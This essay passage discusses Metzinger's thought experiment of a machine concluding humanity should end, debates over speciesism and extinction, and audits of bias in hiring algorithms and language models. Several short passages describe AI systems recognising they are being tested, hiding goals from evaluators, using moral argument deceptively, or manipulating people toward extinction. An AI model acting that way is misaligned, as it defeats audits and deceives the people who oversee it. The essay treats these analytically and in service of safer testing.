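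Metzinger's machine only tries to make people's own values consistent. He does not assume moral realism, and the machine has no access to moral facts. This makes its verdict harder to dismiss as alien. It also makes the verdict easier to challenge, because if it is meant to reflect what people value, their considered rejection of it is evidence that the machine has misunderstood them.

### Who decides what "ethics" means

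The best reply, *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, comes from someone who shares much of Metzinger's outlook. Gloor wrote it for the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on reducing suffering. Gloor finds existence bias plausible and sees many reasons to think that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, but objects that the thought experiment is based only on how life feels and leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. For example, a runner who spends most of a marathon in pain may still be right to be glad they ran it.

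Gloor's main objection is that there is probably no single correct way to teach an AI "ethics", so its builders must first decide what they mean by the word. They might have it infer people's values from the choices people make. It would then see people choosing to stay alive and have children, and could never conclude that a bias had misled them. Or the builders might have it work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent. But people can resolve an inconsistency in several ways. Someone who wants to be safe and also wants to ride a motorcycle could sell the motorcycle or accept the risk, and learning more about accidents might not settle which. If a machine announced that our deepest wish was for humanity to end, it might therefore only be reporting a choice its builders had made, perhaps without realizing it.

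Gloor suggests that people might accept the machine's conclusion if it could eventually persuade them, by honest argument, that the conclusion followed from what they care about on reflection. If it could not, they would have to decide whether to trust their design of the machine or their own judgement. They could also rule out this conclusion before switching the machine on, which would protect them from a disastrous mistake but would also mean that no argument could ever call the value of continued existence into question. Gloor prefers a cooperative project that helps everyone understand their own values and then finds a compromise. Such a compromise would probably exclude universal anti-natalism but could include Scenario 2.

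### Taking humanity's side

Some moral theories ask what an ideal observer would want, meaning someone who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. Metzinger's machine is close to being such an observer. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2008) asks what it would be like to take on all that suffering even for a few seconds. He thinks it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide them would annihilate the planet if they could. He concludes that we should reject the ideal observer as a moral guide rather than accept that the planet should be destroyed.

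Bernard Williams thinks there is no cosmic standpoint from which humans matter or fail to matter. In his view, they matter to one another and need no other justification for caring about each other. The course notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* fairly object that people who deny that humans are more important than other animals are also judging from a human point of view, so they don't need a cosmic standpoint either.

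Williams tests loyalty to humans with stories about visitors from space. If the visitors want to kill us, we fight. In a harder case, the visitors are reasonable and benevolent, with long experience of running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much self-assertion by a species causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans would collaborate on principle and others would resist.

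In the last story, fair-minded and farsighted visitors study our history and conclude that we cannot be reformed and that this part of the universe will not improve until someone removes us. Williams does not say that they would be right, or that the collaborators would have to agree with them. But he thinks that collaborators who hesitated could not rule out that their reluctance was one more self-serving prejudice. At that point, he writes, the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

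The question makes people notice that they have a loyalty, and most will know their answer at once. But their answer doesn't show whether the visitors are mistaken. Both sides in a civil war ask the same question, and at least one is usually wrong about something important.

### Whether loyalty to humans is like racism

Critics call a preference for humans as such "speciesism" to liken it to racism and sexism. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against two such critics, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer.

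Williams had pointed out that racists, when challenged, usually give further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, while people who rescue a stranger because "it's a human being" feel no need for a further reason. Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident of history. A racist could refuse to give further reasons, and a defender of humanity could offer bad ones, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and never claimed that the difference proved a preference for humans innocent. This corrects Savulescu's reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer the charge that the preference resembles racism, since racism would be no better if racists stopped giving reasons.

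Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He thinks we should value the abilities that make someone a person, such as consciousness and rationality. He imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. Most of us would probably not be very bothered, so species cannot be what we care about.

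Grau replies that the moral idea of "human" is an everyday one, much older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would still be human in that sense. He adds, following the philosopher Cora Diamond, that we do not eat our dead, although the dead have no rationality left to respect. This answers the point about chromosomes well. But the everyday idea depends partly on how people respond to each other, and slave owners' responses excluded the people they enslaved. So appealing to that idea does not show that a particular response is unprejudiced.

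Savulescu later helped develop a more moderate position. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) start from Williams's example of a burning building. When we hear that humans are inside, we send as much help as we can. Pugh and colleagues think we would feel much less need to help if we learned that the humans were permanently unconscious. They then suppose that one room contains a permanently unconscious human, another contains a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the abilities of a person, and we can save only one. They think we must save the extraterrestrial. But if the human is also a person, they think we may plausibly save the human, much as someone may save a drowning brother instead of two strangers.

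They suggest that humans' shared history could justify this partiality, as a family's does, though they think it gives only weak reasons. If they are right, people can favour humans without despising other minds. *Slandering Speciesism* makes the related point that people have treated being human as enough for full moral status, but never as necessary. Film audiences, for example, readily accept the creatures in the *Star Wars* cantina as equals. Someone can fear a superintelligence because it might kill people without holding the prejudice that only humans count.

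Singer accepts that weak partiality would hardly justify defying visitors who really were right. If there were no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he says, we should reject the instinct to stand by our own species and reply, "I'm on the side that does what is right." But he finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever conclude this. An ideal observer would count pleasure as well as pain, and only an extreme pessimist would expect that observer to want the planet destroyed.

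Grau doubts that pleasure would help. He recalls the scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to create a happy world if it requires torturing one child to death. A decent person who felt all the world's suffering might be in such torment that no amount of joy could make up for it. That is a good reason not to let such a person decide, but Singer's observer only needs to understand the suffering, just as a judge can understand how much pain there is in a hospital without feeling all of it.

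Savulescu answers the visitors differently, saying that self-interest could give people reason to resist even if morality required them to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams asked whether people who believe in universal principles could morally justify resisting. But Savulescu's answer holds for fear, because people can have good reason to fear someone who is doing nothing wrong.

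### How humans treat other animals

Some people fear that a superintelligence would treat humans as humans treat less intelligent animals. *Gorgons Visit Earth*, a post on the pro-animal-research blog Speaking of Research, discusses a version of this scenario. The Gorgons are aliens so advanced that our greatest cities look to them like ant mounds. They want to learn more about biology and debate whether to perform harmful experiments on humans. Opponents of animal research ask what we could say to stop them.

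The post replies that if the Gorgons had no morality, asking whether they may do it would mean nothing to them. If they did have morality, they would see that humans also understand principles such as the golden rule, and would leave us alone. In the comments, the philosopher Robert C. Jones objects that moral agency comes in degrees. Children acquire it gradually, so aliens might have much more of it than adult humans. Another comment describes an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions and typically shared chocolate with them. People still experiment on rats despite this behaviour, so the Gorgons might not be swayed by a little human decency.

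The comparison with animals is some evidence of danger. Humans are the only species known to be so much more intelligent than other animals, and they often treat those animals terribly. According to Jones, people in the United States alone kill ten billion vertebrates for food each year. But one species is a very small sample, and some causes of its behaviour, such as an evolved taste for meat, would not apply to AI.

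A mind with alien goals might also harm people for other reasons. Farmers who clear a forest or spray a field usually have nothing against the animals there and only want the land or the crop. Where instrumental convergence holds, it would lead such a mind to harm people in the same way. Many shoppers believe factory farming is cruel but buy its products anyway, and a superintelligence might ignore our moral objections just as easily. Language models also learn from the writing of humans, most of whom eat animals, and that writing includes their excuses for doing so.

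Williams observes that other animals cannot ask for a justification or understand one, so human beings will always have to act as their trustees. Humans could at least argue with a superintelligence, though that would help only if it cared about the answer.

The comparison also exposes an inconsistency. Williams recalls an argument by the philosopher Robert Nozick that if we may eat animals because they are less intelligent than we are, visitors as far above us as we are above animals may eat us. Williams suggests that meat-eaters could reply that pigs fall below some absolute level of understanding, which humans reach however clever the visitors are. But it is suspicious that humans have drawn this line just below themselves, and the visitors could draw another just below their own level.

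Singer's *Speciesism and moral status* (2009) proposes replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that also covers animals. On that view, as on Agar's, a superintelligence might count for more than any of us. *Humanism* (2019) argues instead that being human matters in itself, and that people born with severe cognitive disabilities have the same worth as everyone else. That protects vulnerable people from other people, but a superintelligence would not be human and could claim the same loyalty to its own kind. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him was in the right, and that he was also right to strike it down.

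The argument from animals can reveal both a danger from AI and hypocrisy in the people who fear it. Hypocrites may still judge a danger well, so noticing the inconsistency is a reason to treat animals better but not a reason to fear AI less.

### Whether our extinction would be bad

People who fear such a mind also assume that the outcome would be bad. Torres examines this assumption for the case where a superintelligence causes human extinction. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that people suffered or died early. To clarify the remaining disagreements, Torres separates "Going Extinct", the process, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows. Similarly, a person might fear dying but not being dead.

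Equivalence views hold that only how humanity goes extinct matters. Further-loss views hold that extinction would also make the world worse because of the happiness, art or science that would never exist. Pro-extinctionist views hold that the world would be better without people. Torres applies each view to a violent extinction and to one in which a superintelligence persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity disappears over 120 years.

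| View | The AI kills everyone | People freely stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad, and much worse because of what is lost | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist (most versions) | A very bad process, followed by a better state | Very good |

People who believe that extinction involves further losses can consider those losses enormous. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that if everyone refused to have children, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres mostly favours an equivalence view, but stresses that extinction by catastrophe would be horrific on that view too. People who knew that the world was ending might suffer a kind of despair that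 other disasters do not cause.

Fear of a murderous AI does not depend on a controversial theory of value, as the first column of the table shows. Even most people who want humanity to disappear oppose killing anyone. The views differ on a machine like Metzinger's, which would only argue. In Torres's version, the machine convinces people through a "superpower" of social manipulation, which makes it doubtful that they choose freely. If it could have talked everyone into anything, their agreement would be weak evidence of what they wanted.

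People who say they want to prevent human extinction may also disagree about whether any humans need to survive. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, a superintelligence that killed everyone and took our place would not have caused human extinction.

### When the feared mind might be right

If a superintelligence were right that humanity should end, it would still be fitting for people to fear it, because they would stand to lose their lives, or the children and future they had hoped for. The truth of its view would affect whether they should resist, but they would be in danger either way.

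Fear of a mind that only revealed our biases would be harder to defend. Learning that you have hired people unfairly is unpleasant but useful. Someone who feared AI mainly for this reason should be about as uneasy about an oracle that only answered questions as about an agent that controlled factories. The main arguments for fearing AI concern what it could do with power, so they give more reason to fear the agent. Metzinger's forecast of war does not show that people fear correction, since they might fight his machine simply to avoid being the last generation. A chatbot that learns to please its users is also more likely to confirm their biases than to expose them.

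It would be very hard to tell whether such a mind had discovered something or made a mistake. No program can check a moral argument the way Lean checks a mathematical proof, because people disagree about which premises to start from. A machine that announced that humanity should end might have understood something we can't. It might also have inherited an error from its builders, or want the planet for something else and use moral language to get it.

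Suppose we give a 10% chance to the view that humanity should end. Suppose also that 90% of superintelligences would endorse this view if it were right, and 30% would endorse it if it were wrong. Hearing a superintelligence endorse it should then raise our estimate to 25%. If only 1% would endorse it when it was wrong, our estimate should rise to about 91%. The result depends most on how often a mistaken or dishonest mind would endorse the view, and nobody currently knows how often that would happen.

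People could test this by building several such systems, with different training and different accounts of ethics, and seeing whether the systems agree. Agreement would be weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same human writing. People could also ask the machine to argue the opposite case. If it persuaded just as many listeners that humanity should continue, its persuasiveness would not count as evidence. This check would strengthen Gloor's test, which relies on the absence of trickery even though humans might be unable to detect it.

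Researchers could also try to remove existence bias from some volunteers and ask them again whether life was worth living. But they would find it hard to tell whether the treatment had removed a bias or added one. People with severe depression can lose the wish to live, and doctors treat this as a symptom rather than an insight.

If the machine used force, it would break a rule that nearly all advocates of extinction accept, which would also be a strong reason to doubt its benevolence. A kind mind would probably begin with Scenario 2, since relieving suffering does not require anyone to give up their future. It might object to delay because about 130 million babies are born each year and, if it is right, each birth is a harm. But people can correct a mistaken delay whenever they like, unlike a mistaken extinction. We could reasonably listen carefully to such a mind, and even change our behaviour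 because of what it said about our biases, while refusing to give it the power to act on its conclusion.

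## Machines that reveal human prejudice, and whether distant fears distract from it

Machines less capable than Metzinger's superintelligence already expose human prejudice. A system that learns from records of human decisions tends to repeat the prejudices in them, which people can then measure. Some critics think that fear of superintelligence distracts from the harm such systems do now.

### How a program learns a prejudice

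In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to help choose which applicants to interview. Two senior lecturers there told the Commission for Racial Equality, a British public body, that the program discriminated against women and people whose names did not sound European. A 1988 editorial, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reported that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

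According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the program reproduced the pattern in earlier years' admission files. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) adds that an employee had deliberately given women and non-white applicants negative weightings so that the program's choices would match the human selectors'. A selector could have denied, perhaps sincerely, caring about sex or race, but the program's weightings could be inspected.

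In a modern system, nobody has to add the weightings by hand. Suppose men and women apply with equally good grades, and past selectors interviewed 50% of the men but only 40% of the women. A model learns to predict these decisions using the same logarithmic measure of error as a language model. If it gives every woman a 50% chance, its average error for women is about 0.693. If it gives them a 40% chance, the error falls to

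−0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.673

Training therefore moves the model towards the selectors' prejudice, because treating women equally would make its predictions less accurate. Deleting applicants' sex from the files may not help much if other details, such as the name of a girls' school, reveal it.

Deleting such information sometimes makes matters worse. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, imagine teachers whose racial bias leads them to write weaker recommendation letters for some pupils. A model that predicts college grades could correct for this only if it had information about race, which would let it learn that those pupils do better than their letters suggest. The medical school's program could not have corrected for bias in this way, because it was built to predict the selectors' opinion, not how well the students would do.

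### What recent tests of language models have found

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this test to 14 language models, using 24,024 pairs for each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the candidate with a distinctively white name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with a distinctively Black name in 443. The difference is 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Only one of the models dates from 2023, so this is limited evidence about how the older generation behaved as a whole.

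In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, using profiles that explicitly stated each candidate's sex, race and any disability. The table compares the fully trained models with human employers in earlier experiments.

| Candidates compared | Human employers' positive responses | Language models' selections |
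|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black candidates, compared with white | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

Wang and colleagues then compared ten of these models with versions that had only been through pre-training. The later training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the later training, rather than human text alone, drives most of the effect.

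That doesn't mean human text contains little prejudice, because the pre-trained models hardly responded to candidates' qualifications either, so they were barely making hiring decisions. The later training increased the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Part of what Wang and colleagues measured may therefore be a model learning to use the whole profile, although the effects of sex and race grew even more than the weight on qualifications.

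In a third test, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, again changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, whose profiles stated race, whereas a name only hints at it. But they show how much a verdict about a model can depend on how it is tested.

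### Why a program is easier to question than a person

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. People lie about their reasons and often do not know them. A manager cannot judge an application afresh once she has seen it, but anyone with access to a program can rerun it thousands of times with only the applicant's name changed. They can also check which data the program was trained on and what its designers trained it to predict. If a company trained a program to find salespeople who would bring in the most revenue, the records would show that choice, and a court could ask whether it was reasonable. All this depends on the company keeping its data and records and letting others examine them. Without rules requiring this, Kleinberg and colleagues warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

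Outsiders often lack that access. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software, and says that every one rejected him. He and three others are suing Workday for discrimination. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that they have not yet proven any of their claims, and that the court refused to make Workday hand over data on its customers' applicants, because that data belongs to the employers.

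Laws that require audits have had trouble too. Since July 2023, New York City has made employers publish statistics on how their automated hiring tools treat people of different sexes and races. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) found only 116 of these audits by November 2024, and describe extensive difficulty locating them and extracting information from them. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

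Even an auditor with full access can get a meaningless result. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. They also did so when the applications differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties were not evidence about how the models treat race. When asked afterwards what these requests were for, the models described them as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the candidates also differed in quality. An employer that audited its system with applications identical except for the names could get a perfect score and learn nothing about how the system treats real candidates. Evaluation awareness creates the same weakness in tests for hidden goals.

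Auditors can also mislead themselves. Vohra and Ravikiran at first seemed to find a large racial effect when they reworded their instructions, but the Black and white names had been attached to different applications. The effect almost disappeared once they compared the names on the same applications. In the ranking tests, being first on the list helped candidates at least as much as any demographic difference.

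### Seeing one's own bias in a machine

People seem more willing to recognise a prejudice when it appears to be a machine's. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* describes nine experiments in which participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. Photographs or names revealed irrelevant facts such as a driver's age or a host's race. Participants then judged how much these facts had influenced either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings. They saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings, even when the researchers had secretly presented participants' own ratings as the algorithm's.

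*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) reports that participants were also more likely to correct decisions they attributed to an algorithm. This is weak evidence against the idea that people fear machines because machines would expose their biases. Blaming the algorithm lets people admit a fault without admitting that it is theirs. But they may then replace the program and go on making the same decisions themselves.

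A biased program can also create prejudice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments in which working with a biased algorithm made people more biased. This effect was as large as the gain in accuracy from working with an accurate algorithm, yet people believed that the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one. A manager who relies on a prejudiced screening tool might therefore come to agree with it and see no reason to audit it.

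### The claim that distant fears distract

In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that people should stop worrying about science fiction and deal with AI's actual problems. He compares the future of AI to a dark room, where people can panic about monsters or turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. His example of an actual problem is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was praising Hitler within 16 hours. Tay shows how a machine can absorb human prejudice, but much more capable systems have appeared since, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous AI could become.

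The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell make similar complaints. Gebru suspects a diversion by people who are themselves investing heavily in AI, and Mitchell says that the focus on existential threats takes attention from things that matter now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning behind such complaints as follows:

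1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

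Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the worry. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills against present harms such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

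Swoboda and colleagues also question the second premise, because attention to one problem does not always reduce attention to another. Worry about extreme risks may lead people to support regulation that also reduces ordinary risks. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about prejudice might spend money on removing biased material from training data, which could do little to prevent a takeover.

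Their reply works well against the claim that politicians now ignore present harms. It works less well against the more modest claim that present harms would have received even more attention if people had talked less about extinction. New laws against deepfakes do not show how many other laws legislators might have passed in that case. One of the paper's writers also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, though readers can check the argument for themselves.

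### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim in three studies, two with 3,000 participants each and a third with 4,800. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated several possible effects of AI.

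The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
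| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How great their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the estimated effects is negative, the direction expected if headlines about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms. That effect narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

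These results are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss discrimination a few minutes later. They are weaker evidence about newspapers, legislatures and research funders, whose limited space, time and money force them to choose between problems that a study participant can rate as equally serious. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

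People who want the public to take AI seriously may have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include staff of advocacy groups, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They report that concern rises when messages are about nearer problems such as jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Whether it distracts and whether it is true

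Fear of superintelligence could be warranted or baseless whether or not it is a harmful distraction. Inferring that the danger is unreal because worrying about it does harm is another instance of the moralistic fallacy.

Critics sometimes treat the two questions as one. In a passage that Price quotes, *Nature*'s editors contrast "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with serious discussion of "actual risks". By using the word "actual", they assume that existential risk is not real, which is the point in dispute. Mitchell does separately argue for doubting the danger, because a superintelligent system would care about our values. That claim needs an argument about intelligence and goals, like those Railton and Heylighen offer, and the existence of biased hiring software does not support it.

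If both dangers are real, people have to decide how to divide their efforts. One reason to work on present harms is that they are certainly happening and people can see whether a remedy works. A catastrophe would be far worse, but nobody knows how much any precaution reduces its probability. Some work helps with both. For example, a way to test models without their detecting the test would improve both audits for racial bias and searches for hidden goals.

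### What inherited prejudice implies about alien goals

The medical school's program and GPT-3.5-turbo support the view that AI systems pick up human faults rather than alien ones. A prejudice copied from people is not alien, because humans share it, even if most would reject it on reflection. It could still be very dangerous in a powerful system, since people have committed many of history's worst crimes out of contempt for some group.

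The newer models are harder to classify because they favour women and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones, which matches neither the behaviour of human employers nor, presumably, anything the developers wanted. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data is public. Among the examples meant to teach safe behaviour, 34% fewer argued for disability equality than for gender equality, and 40% fewer than for racial equality. They cannot be sure that this caused the penalty. If it did, developers who were trying to make a model decent unintentionally biased it through a gap in the data that nobody had noticed.

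This is a small, real example of training producing results its designers did not intend, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But like GPT-4o's unequal valuation of lives, it is a pattern of answers rather than an alien final goal, since nothing suggests that the models look for opportunities to keep disabled people out of work.

The change since 2023 also suggests that developers can alter such tendencies, though not always in the direction or by the amount they want. These tendencies are easier to test for than a hidden goal would be. An auditor who suspects racial bias knows to change the name on an application and compare the answers, but someone looking for a goal that no human has ever had may not know what to change.
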